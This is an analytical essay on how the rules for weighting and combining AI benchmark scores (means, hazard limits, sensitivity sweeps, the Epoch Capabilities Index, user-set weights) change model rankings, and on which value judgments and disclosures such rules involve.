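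AILuminate ranks two systems differently in English and French. In English, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades Gemma 2 9B "Very Good" and Mistral Large with output moderation "Good". The MLCommons results for French reverse these grades. A single grade for both languages would therefore depend on how much weight each language received. But each grade covers a wide range, so the underlying difference could be small.

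### Averages or limits?

The best argument for a plain average is that anyone can check it and redo it with other weights, as long as the component scores are public. Severity weights are harder to justify because there is no agreed scale for comparing a racist insult with a leaked home address. An evaluator who invented a scale could also adjust it until a favored model won. MLCommons' working group considered dozens of proposals just for turning percentages into grades, which suggests that agreeing on numerical severities would be hard.

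But people don't need a complete scale to agree on the extreme cases. Almost everyone would accept that help with a mass-casualty weapon is far worse than financial advice without a disclaimer, even if they disagree about insults and privacy. This is enough to justify a limit that no average can offset:

r(m,h) ≤ c(h) for every severe hazard h

where r(m,h) is model m's rate of harmful answers for hazard h, and c(h) is the highest acceptable rate. The evaluator excludes any model that exceeds a limit and ranks the rest by their average. With a limit of 2% for weapons, Model V fails and Model R passes, without anyone having to decide how many insults equal one weapons answer.

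Under a 2% limit, a model with a rate of 1.9% passes and one with 2.1% fails, although the difference may be due to chance. Once a model passes, reducing its rate further doesn't improve its ranking unless the hazard also counts in the average. A limit set relative to other models, as most of AILuminate's grades are, can also let every model pass when all of them are dangerous.

Strict limits also require a lot of testing. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure, three times as many as AILuminate has for each hazard. The result would apply only to requests like those in the test, so a limit meant to stop determined attackers has to apply to the worst-case rate.

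## How often does the choice of rule change the ranking?

Individual examples are weak evidence of how often rankings reverse, because researchers tend to publish the striking ones. Studies that compare many pairs of models mostly find that changing the rule reverses the order of fewer than one pair in ten. But the pairs that reverse usually have similar scores, as the top models often do, so a new rule can change which model ranks first even if most of the ranking stays the same.

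### Three studies from 2021

Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, reanalyzed 296 evaluations of systems for translation, summarization, image captioning and dialogue. They combined the scores of individual outputs using the mean, the median and the Bradley-Terry model:

| Rules compared | Pairs in opposite order | Different winner | Different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
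| Mean and median | 4% | 18% | 30% |
| Mean and Bradley-Terry | 9% | 40% | 49% |
| Median and Bradley-Terry | 9% | 41% | 55% |

An average evaluation had about 250 pairs of systems, so 9% means about 22 reversals. If any of them involves the leader, the winner changes.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement on many of today's tests. The evaluations used graded scores, such as how many words an output shares with a reference text, so a few unusual outputs could sway the mean. If every item is marked right or wrong, and a tie counts as half a win, the Bradley-Terry model always ranks systems in the same order as the mean.

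In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues ranked 55 language models on every subset of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Six different models came first across the 70 subsets of four tasks. One model could still have won 65 of the 70, so this doesn't show how often the usual winner lost. Dropping half the tasks is also a more drastic change than most evaluators would consider. But on Long Range Arena, a test of models that process long inputs, leaving out a single task changed the leader in two of the four cases they list.

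*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) studied programs that learn to play Atari games by trial and error. Scores were scaled so that random play is 0 and a typical human is 1. The programs' ranking depended on whether the researchers combined these scores using the mean, the median or the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

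Two programs each scored above 50 on one game, James Bond. Such a score alone adds about 0.9 to a mean over 55 games, almost as much as playing every game at human level would. Scores of zero on nearly half of the games, however, don't affect the median. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and less noisy than the median, but it could leave out complete failure on a quarter of the games. Choosing among the three involves deciding whether extraordinary play in one game can make up for poor play in others.

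### Stability in recent benchmarks

Recent benchmarks often look more stable. Park and Kim (2026), in *PRISM-VLM*, tested 42 small models that answer questions about images. The official score is the harmonic mean of seven scores, including counting, following instructions and resistance to pressure, which is the share of right answers that a model keeps when a user challenges it three times. Park and Kim then changed the rule:

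| Change | Rank correlation with the official order |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.992 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.972 |
| Lowest score only | 0.946 |
| Double weight for hallucination and instructions | 0.986 |
| Half weight for resistance to pressure | 0.984 |
| No weight for resistance to pressure | 0.887 |

Gemini 3 Flash came first under every rule, but switching from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean moved some models by up to ten places. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 36th to 26th. It had kept only 8% of its correct answers under pressure, and the reciprocal of that score made up 56% of the sum used to calculate its harmonic mean.

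How Park and Kim scored this test affected the overall ranking more than which mean they used. Haiku mostly changed its answers before the user suggested a wrong one. When Park and Kim penalized a model only for adopting the user's wrong answer, Haiku's score rose from 0.08 to 0.78. The overall ranking then had a correlation of 0.88 with the official one, lower than for any change of mean.

Other benchmark makers report similar stability. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how models use financial tools, replaced the mean of nine measures with their median, and this reversed the order of only about one pair of models in 77. On *NFTBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, the top three models kept their places under three weightings, while Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from fourth to sixth. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) compared the rankings produced by its own weights and by equal weights,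 and found correlations of 0.93 and 0.89, depending on the prompt.

This evidence is limited because benchmark makers choose which alternatives to test and presumably want their ranking to look robust. The alternatives can also be very similar. *DashArena* (2026) got the same order of eight models from three rules, but all three count wins. TabArena's measures agreed partly because most of them favor consistency. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), which measures models' internal workings, rankings by the mean or median had correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 with the default ranking, but ranking by the minimum gave a correlation of −0.31 on one measure, which means the order was partly reversed.

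### How a model can move ten places in a stable ranking

The correlations in the table for PRISM-VLM are Spearman correlations. If d(m) is the number of places that model m moves and there are n models, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d(m)² / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 if no model moves and −1 if the order is completely reversed. With 42 models, n(n² − 1) is 74,046, so even large moves have little effect:

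| Change among 42 models | Σ d(m)² | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First and second swap places | 2 | 0.9998 |
| Every model swaps places with a neighbor | 42 | 0.997 |
| One model rises ten places and ten fall by one | 110 | 0.991 |

A correlation of 0.946 corresponds to a typical move of about four places. Rankings that agree this closely are good enough for separating strong models from weak ones, which is easy when scores run from 0.065 to 0.719, as they do in PRISM-VLM. They are almost useless for choosing between the best two. With only five models, swapping the first two would lower the correlation to 0.90.

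In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) took five established tests and kept the half of the questions that, among models of equal ability, least favored particular model families such as Llama or Qwen. They then reweighted these questions so that each subject and level of difficulty kept its share. This changed the order of 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families, but 31% to 47% of pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other.

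Some of those reversals would happen with any shorter test. When Zheng and Yang instead kept a random set of questions with the same mix of subjects and difficulty, 11% to 35% of the close pairs changed order. The targeted selection reversed clearly more pairs than the random one on four of the five tests, but targeting made no difference on the fifth.

First place is often the least stable because the best models tend to have close scores. But a leader with a clear margin can be very secure. In PRISM-VLM, Gemini 3 Flash led with 0.719 and kept first place under all six changes of rule. The next three models scored 0.675, 0.673 and 0.671, and four of the six changes altered the order of second to fourth place.

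### When reversals are likely

For weighted means, it is possible to work out exactly when two models change places. Let d(t) be the first model's lead on task t, and let L(w) be its overall lead under weights w. Under new weights v, its lead is

L(v) = L(w) + Σ (v(t) − w(t)) × d(t)

The order changes only if the last term is negative and larger than the original lead. That is more likely when the totals are close, and when the models are specialized, so that each has large leads on different tasks. Three models in PRISM-VLM meet both conditions:

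| Model | Resistance to pressure | Hallucination | Counting | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.357 | 0.517 | 0.618 | 0.576 | 0.624 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.314 | 0.716 | 0.573 | 0.570 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.890 | 0.556 | 0.508 | 0.569 | 0.627 |

GPT-4.1 mini has the highest harmonic mean of the three but the lowest arithmetic mean. Motif was a similar specialist in the South Korean contest. A few very poor results similarly affected the rankings of coding agents.

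Reversals are also more likely when a benchmark has few tasks, because each task then has a large share of the total weight. Dropping one of three equally weighted tasks removes a third of the weight, while dropping one of MMLU's 57 subjects removes less than 2%.

The correlation between tasks matters too. If models that do well on one test do badly on another, their strengths and weaknesses cancel out and their totals end up close together. Suppose two tests have equal weights, and an evaluator changes the weights to 75% and 25%. If scores on both tests follow a bell curve with the same spread, the expected share of reversed pairs is:

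| Correlation between the tests | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 8.9% |
| 0 | 14.8% |
| −0.5 | 22.7% |

Scores on MMLU's subjects are correlated about as strongly as in the first row. Dehghani and colleagues found much weaker agreement on a suite of 19 image tasks, where the rankings on individual tasks had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and some of the correlations were negative.

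### When reversals are impossible

One model *dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Every d(t) is then zero or positive, so no weighted mean with non-negative weights can rank the dominated model higher. The same holds for any *monotone* rule, where raising a model's score on a task never lowers its combined score. The geometric and harmonic means, the minimum and the mean win rate are all monotone, though some can produce a tie. A measure of evenness, such as the standard deviation across languages, is not monotone.

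In PRISM-VLM, Gemini 3 Flash beats Gemini 2.0 Flash on all seven scores, so it ranks higher whatever weights are chosen. Gemini 3 Flash also beats Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on every score except instruction following. In a weighted arithmetic mean with equal weights for the other six scores, instruction following would need about 63% of the total weight to put Flash-Lite ahead.

*LivingArena* (2026), in which models write questions for each other, varied the weight of asking relative to answering from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 ranked first in both asking and answering, so it dominated the other models and had to lead at every weight tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked second when only answering counted and fifth at every other weight tested.

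Even if no model dominates all the others, dominance can shorten the list of candidates. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) compared models on coding, mathematics and instruction following, and found three on the *strict Pareto frontier*, the set of models that no single rival beats on every objective. The choice of weights can then affect only which of the three comes first.

With few tasks, one model may dominate another by chance. If there are three independent tasks and no ties, one of two equally good models will lead on all three a quarter of the time. With ten tasks, this happens only about 0.2% of the time, but real dominance is also rarer.

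A model's lead can also disappear when evaluators look at smaller groups of tasks. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) measured the running time, memory use and energy consumption of code from 13 models. GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other beat by a statistically significant margin on any of the three measures. But on one of the two problem sets, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest code in Python and PHP, so someone who works only in Python might choose Opus.

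### Confidence intervals and weight sweeps

A confidence interval for a model's lead helps show whether the lead would hold on a new set of questions if the weights stayed the same. A *sensitivity analysis* uses the same scores to recalculate the ranking under other reasonable rules. A lead can pass either check and fail the other. A sensitivity analysis that tries a range of weights is called a *sweep*.

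In the invented example, A leads B by 4.75 points on the micro average. If the questions are random samples and the two models' errors are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 8.0, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. But moving 16 percentage points of weight from English to coding would eliminate it. Suppose a new model, N, scores one point higher than B on every task. No choice of weights can put B ahead of N, but the interval for N's lead runs from about −2.5 to 4.5, so B could easily be the better model.

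*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) applied both checks to SWE-bench Verified. One submission solved 79.2% of the problems and another solved 78.8%, but when every code repository had equal weight, the second led by 78.0% to 76.8%. Each score's interval was about 15 points wide, so neither order is well established.

Huang then examined all 45 pairs among the top ten submissions, again weighting repositories equally and treating gaps under two points as too small to matter. Only five pairs had a clear winner regardless of the weights. One pair was clearly sensitive to the weights, and the other 39 were inconclusive. After a correction for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) similarly could not separate any of 29 pairs of neighboring entries at the top of the same leaderboard.

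A sweep that ignores sampling error can also make a ranking look more sensitive to the weights than it is. In one of Huang's simulations, one agent was truly better on every group of tasks. A method based only on how far the estimated lead moved wrongly classified the result as sensitive to the weights in 47 of 300 runs, while a method that allowed for sampling error identified the lead as stable in 99.7% of runs.

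The result of a sweep also depends on which weights it includes. *Skill-Use* (2026) found stable rankings when the weight of one component ranged from 0.25 to 0.75, but they may not hold for someone who would give it 0.9. Including every possible weight isn't always better. In the invented example, B wins with 46% of all possible combinations of weights, C with 35% and A with 19%, but there is no reason to treat all the combinations as equally plausible, so these figures aren't the models' chances of being best. The sweep is more useful for finding where the winner changes. C can win only if Swahili has at least 39% of the weight, so a buyer who would give Swahili less can rule out C without settling on exact weights.

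## Can any combined score be neutral, and who should choose the rule?

A buyer can rule out model C in the invented example by knowing roughly how much Swahili matters. The maker of a public leaderboard serves many buyers at once and may want a score that takes no side between them. The argument that no such score exists has three premises:

1. If each of two models is better than the other at something, ranking them requires a trade-off between tasks.
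2. The test scores do not determine that trade-off.
3. Choosing a trade-off means judging what matters.

The first premise already excludes cases in which one model dominates the other. The second is hard to deny, because A's and B's component scores stay the same whether English counts for a third of the total or four fifths, and adding more questions would only make those scores more precise.

A critic might object to the third premise by pointing out that weights can be chosen at random, without anyone making a value judgment. The ranking would still trade English scores against Swahili scores at some rate, and a buyer would need a reason to accept that rate. So the argument shows that nobody can justify such a ranking without a value judgment, which is a little weaker than showing that somebody always makes one. Nor does it show that all rankings are equally good, since some weights suit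 a given user far better than others.

### The comparison with IQ tests

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that AI benchmarks share this problem with IQ tests. They call intelligence a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, like "healthy" or "open-minded". Calling people intelligent praises their abilities, so deciding which abilities to include involves deciding which ones deserve praise. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first IQ test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties, and that purpose helped determine what counted as intelligence.

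Some psychologists hope to avoid the problem by defining intelligence statistically. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a general factor, g. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li object that g covers only the most general level of ability. They add that researchers still disagree about the narrower abilities below it and about whether g changes with the set of tests. Psychologists also defend IQ tests by showing that scores predict health, education and careers, outcomes they chose because people value them.

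Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also see value judgments at work when researchers average eight language tasks and present the result as progress toward general language understanding. "There is no value-neutral path to benchmarks with leaderboards," they write. Their claim is most convincing for broad labels such as "intelligence" and "safety". There is much less praise in the label "share of these 66 command-line problems solved", although someone still had to pick the problems.

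They do keep a place for neutrality. Once people have decided what to test and what standard of evidence to apply, only considerations that help find the truth should affect the results. An evaluator may have good reasons to weight Swahili heavily, but those reasons don't justify marking Swahili answers generously.

### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. They must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended this *argument from inductive risk* to choices scientists make during a study, such as how to classify a borderline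 tumor in a rat's liver.

AI evaluators face both kinds of choice: they have to decide whether a borderline reply counts as harmful, and how sure they need to be before they say that a model is safe enough. The second choice depends on how much worse it is to pass an unsafe model than to fail a safe one, which no test result can show. The formula for when a model should risk an answer applies here too. If passing an unsafe model is 99 times as bad as failing a safe one, an evaluator should be more than 99% sure that a model is safe before passing it.

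Inductive risk and the trade-off between English and Swahili are separate reasons to doubt that a ranking can be neutral, because only the first would disappear if the scores were certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence supports that figure. Still, a published confidence interval leaves much more of the decision to the reader than a pass mark does.

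### Equal weights as a neutral default

The best argument for equal weights is that a benchmark maker with no reason to favor one task over another should treat them alike. Equal weights are also easy to check, and they leave the maker less room to help a favored developer.

But the maker still has to decide what should count equally. In the invented example, A wins if every question counts equally, and B wins if every task does. Having no reason to favor anything supports both rules, so the maker can't use it to choose between them.

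Equal weights can also give absurd results. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a leaderboard that combines accuracy with speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. It gives accuracy half the weight, because equal weights would favor useless models that use little time and memory. A new calculation from the published figures suggests that this concern was justified. With equal weights, a program that always gives the same answer would beat the most accurate model by about 70 to 67 at judging the sentiment of reviews and other texts. The program is right only 36% of the time, by the main performance measure, but it is fast. It also counts as perfectly fair and robust, because changing a name or adding a typo never changes its answer.

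Equal weights can therefore be impartial between developers without being neutral about what matters. They are a reasonable convention when the tasks are similarly important and the benchmark's maker knows little about its users, but both conditions need checking.

### Letting statistics set the weights

The research organization Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) without setting the weights by hand, according to its *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to measure progress over long periods, which is difficult with individual benchmarks because models quickly reach the top scores, and old and new models have often taken different tests.

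The method gives each model m a capability C(m), and each benchmark b a difficulty D(b) and a slope α(b). The expected score is

s(m,b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(b) × (C(m) − D(b))))

A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, which test designers call discrimination, determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

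| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for values that fit the whole table of results. If one model was run on tests 1 and 2 and another on tests 2 and 3, the software can compare them through test 2. It also gives a range of plausible values for each estimate. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

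Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and says it measures a broad capability useful across many tasks. Good evidence supports this. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component benchmarks, though this is partly because the index is calculated from them. More persuasively, Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), which measure how long a task AI agents can complete. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

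This supports the strongest version of the statistical reply. If the goal is to predict how well a model will do on other similar tests, nobody has to decide how much coding matters, because we can measure from the data which scores predict best.

But a test can be a good predictor without being important. If two benchmarks are equally noisy, their influence on a model's estimated capability is roughly proportional to α²s(1 − s), where s is the model's expected score. For a model with an ECI of 145, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML. For a model at 165, which should score about 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML, WeirdML would count about 30% more than ARC-AGI. This weighting makes sense for estimating capability, since a test that a model nearly always passes gives little information, but it would be a poor measure of what users need.

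Tests that disagree with the rest also lose influence, because the software gives them shallow slopes or treats them as noisy. If Swahili scores correlated only weakly with other scores, the Swahili test would hardly affect the index, however many people speak the language. Lin and Lin's weights, by contrast, tend to give more influence to benchmarks whose descriptions are unlike the others. Both methods are statistical, but choosing between them requires a view of what the index is for.

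People also choose which benchmarks go into the index. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and hard enough to distinguish between good models. "Economically valuable" is openly a value judgment, and choosing "widely used" benchmarks means relying on the judgments of whoever made them popular. The main index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 for a separate cyber index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would effectively double its weight.

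They also acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes the data behind the index and finds that one general dimension captures about half the variation in scores. A second, much weaker dimension distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

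The article offers two explanations for the general dimension. There may be one underlying ability, or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. If the second explanation is right, the general dimension partly reflects what customers will pay for, and so do the value judgments in the index.

### Only describing

A leaderboard's maker could say that the total is just a description. "With equal weights, B scores 65 and A scores 60" is true regardless of what anyone values, and readers can decide whether equal weights suit them.

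This is right about the sentence, but less so about a table headed "best models" or an index with "intelligence" in its name, because those words amount to a recommendation. The maker has also chosen one true statement from many. "On the micro average, A scores 82.5 and B scores 77.8" is just as true as the earlier statement, and a maker who publishes only the earlier one steers readers toward B. Sometimes the total is also used to make a decision. South Korea's ministry eliminated the team with the lowest total, so it couldn't have defended its weights by saying that it was only describing the models.

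Benchmark makers can make fewer value judgments on readers' behalf by naming the rule for combining scores wherever the result appears and avoiding words such as "best". But readers who overlook the rule will still treat the ranking as a recommendation.

### Publishing only the table

A more radical solution is to publish every score and no total. This keeps all the information and lets readers apply their own priorities. Ma and colleagues combine scores within a task, such as sentiment analysis, but not across tasks, partly because some tasks are more closely correlated than others.

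But a table without a total still reflects its maker's choice of tests, and readers can't give weight to a test the maker left out. Epoch AI's article on "Claudiness" describes a table in Google's Gemini 3 release that showed the model leading on nineteen benchmarks, which clearly favored Gemini 3 even without a total.

If a benchmark doesn't publish a total, readers who have to choose one model will combine the scores themselves. Many will probably count how often each model comes first, which is the plurality rule. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept that a total can be appropriate when it simplifies a decision, as long as people recognize that publishing one is a choice. Leaving out the total makes most sense when users' needs differ so much that no default would suit many of them.

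### What users want and what leaderboards reward

If every ranking involves a value judgment, it matters who makes it. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) explain why the leaderboard maker's choice may serve users badly. They use the economic concept of *utility*, the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They treat a leaderboard as a consumer that cares only about a model's rank, and compare its preferences with those of people who use the models.

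Suppose three models score 78%, 81% and 92% on a task. A small, fast model that scored 85% might be ideal for many users, but it would only come second, so a developer who wants to lead the ranking has little reason to build it. Most leaderboards also ignore size, energy use and response time. GPT-3 led on several tasks when it came out, but its 175 billion parameters made it too large for most researchers to reproduce. Users benefit when a model handles unusual inputs well or treats groups fairly, even if its rank stays the same.

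Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no single ranking can satisfy everyone. They want leaderboards to require developers to report the resources their models use, and they suggest letting users set their own weights and filter out models that are too large.

They propose estimating the shared preferences of a group with a common purpose, such as programmers of online games. One way is to ask people how much they would pay to cut response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. But richer users can offer more for the same benefit, so adding up the answers would give them more influence. Another is to see which models people already use. Companies rarely publish that information, however, and people may have chosen without knowing the alternatives.

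### Letting users set the weights

Dynaboard put the idea of user-set weights into practice. Users move the weights of the five measures, and the site ranks the models again immediately. Since gigabytes and percentages have different units, the site first estimates how much of each measure developers have been giving up for accuracy. It sorts the models by accuracy and compares neighbors in the list. If a(i) is the accuracy of the i-th model and x(i,k) its result on measure k, then

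R(k) = average of |x(i,k) − x(i+1,k)| / |a(i) − a(i+1)|

Score(m) = Σ w(k) × x(m,k) / R(k)

For accuracy itself, R is 1. By default, accuracy gets half of the weight and the other four measures get an eighth each. On the sentiment task, these weights rank FastText, a small, fast model, last of seven. When Ma and colleagues divided the weight among accuracy, speed and memory, FastText rose to third.

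The conversion can depend heavily on a single model, which users can't see from the weights. Two neighboring models, RoBERTa and T5, differ by only 0.54 points of accuracy but by almost 5 gigabytes of memory, and that pair accounts for 63% of the sum behind the exchange rate for memory. Without T5 on the list, a gigabyte would be worth about 3.6 times as many points of accuracy. If accuracy, speed and memory were weighted equally, removing T5 would also move FastText from third place to first and the most accurate model, DeBERTa, from first to fifth. Ma and colleagues warn that scores can change as models are added, and regard the exchange rates only as a starting point.

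The defaults probably matter a great deal too, since many people keep the default option in other settings, such as workplace pensions. On Dynaboard, each task's "task owners" choose the default weights and datasets, so they have more influence than users might expect from the sliders. Changing the defaults also takes some expertise, because a user may know that speed matters but not whether it should get 20% or 40% of the weight.

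With adjustable weights, the developers of A, B and C could each advertise first place under a different setting. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call a similar problem "rigging". When a field hasn't agreed on its benchmarks, researchers have an incentive to pick the evaluation that best fits their model. A site could discourage developers from choosing flattering weights by showing the default rank next to every customized one.

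### Asking everyone affected

User-set weights don't help people who never visit the leaderboard but are affected by the model someone else picks. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes deriving the weights from surveys of several groups, such as developers, users and experts. The surveys use *conjoint analysis*, a market research method in which people choose between hypothetical options that differ in several ways at once, such as an accurate but slow system and a faster one that makes more mistakes. Their choices show how much they value each feature.

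The framework turns these values into a weight w(h,k) for each group h and measure k, and combines the groups:

w(k) = Σ a(h) × w(h,k) / Σ a(h)

The importance of each group, a(h), could reflect its size or its institutional role. Suppose one group in the invented example wants weights of 80% for English, 15% for coding and 5% for Swahili, and another wants 10%, 30% and 60%:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
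|---|---|---|---|
| First group's weights | 82.5 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| Second group's weights | 45.0 | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Groups count equally | 63.8 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| First group counts nine times as much | 78.8 | 75.3 | 64.0 |

If the groups count equally, B wins, although neither group puts it first. B may be a good compromise for a government that needs one model. If each group could have its own model, B would be worse for both than their first choices.

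Somebody still has to set a(h), since the surveys don't determine it. The weights also depend on the formula used to convert survey values. If a group values accuracy at 2 and speed at 1, one formula that Waggoner suggests would give accuracy 73% of the weight, and another would give it 55%. Adding the groups' numbers also assumes that they are comparable across groups, the same assumption that lets averages avoid Arrow's theorem.

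Waggoner would update the weights as preferences change. One version also adjusts them to reduce the variation between measures. This favors balance, which is another value judgment. Frequent updates would make it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's. The framework has no empirical results yet, so it is unclear how well people could answer such surveys. Someone who doesn't know what a robustness score of 79 means in practice can't easily say what it is worth. The workers' survey behind Haupt and colleagues' welfare model avoided this problem by asking about familiar tasks.

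Who should choose the rule therefore depends on who bears the consequences. A company buying a model for its own staff can set its own weights. When a public body chooses for others, it should consult the people affected and then take responsibility for the weights, because no one can hold a survey to account. The maker of a general leaderboard has to choose a default and should say whom it is meant to suit.

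### What to disclose

Current official guidance covers part of this. *Best Practice* (2026) is advice for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the US. Under this advice, evaluators should state why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure before they start. They should also justify their choice of tasks and metrics, measure distinct components separately, and record any changes to the procedure. The advice allows for different purposes. For example, a company screening job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones. But interpreting results is outside the document's scope.

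In the US, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices, including some for analyzing and reporting results. NIST said in November 2025 that it would explore weighting the indicators in its own index of risk in AI applications and set out the mathematics more formally. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, according to the International Network. An evaluation could meet those standards even if its weights were not explained.

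Publishing the full table of task scores is the most useful step, because readers can then apply other rules themselves. Nobody could have recalculated the Korean results if the ministry had released only the totals. Evaluators can publish task scores without revealing private test questions. Ma and colleagues say that anyone who quotes a Dynaboard score should also give the model's rank, the other models' scores and the weights.

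If a benchmark's maker gives a reason for each weight, readers can see what they are disagreeing with. For example, readers can check the claim "Swahili gets 20% because a fifth of our users speak it," and someone who wants extra priority for badly served users can say so. If part of the reason is statistical, such as a noisy score, the maker should state that part separately.

Benchmark makers should also publish the results under other rules for combining scores, as in a sensitivity analysis, including rules a critic would choose. Readers need to know if the winner changes when systems are ranked by their results for the worst-served group.

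Finally, makers should fix the rule before they know the results. The rule should cover conversion formulas, missing scores, failed runs and ties as well as weights, because the Korean dispute showed that fixing the weights alone is not enough. If an index estimates its weights from the data, its makers can at least fix the estimation method and the criteria for including benchmarks.

Developers also learn from an early announcement of the rule which tests are worth training for, so announcing early works best when the questions are private. Benchmark makers will sometimes have to change a rule, for example when every leading model gets nearly full marks on a test. They can then announce the new weights before the next round of testing and score the current models under both the old and new weights.
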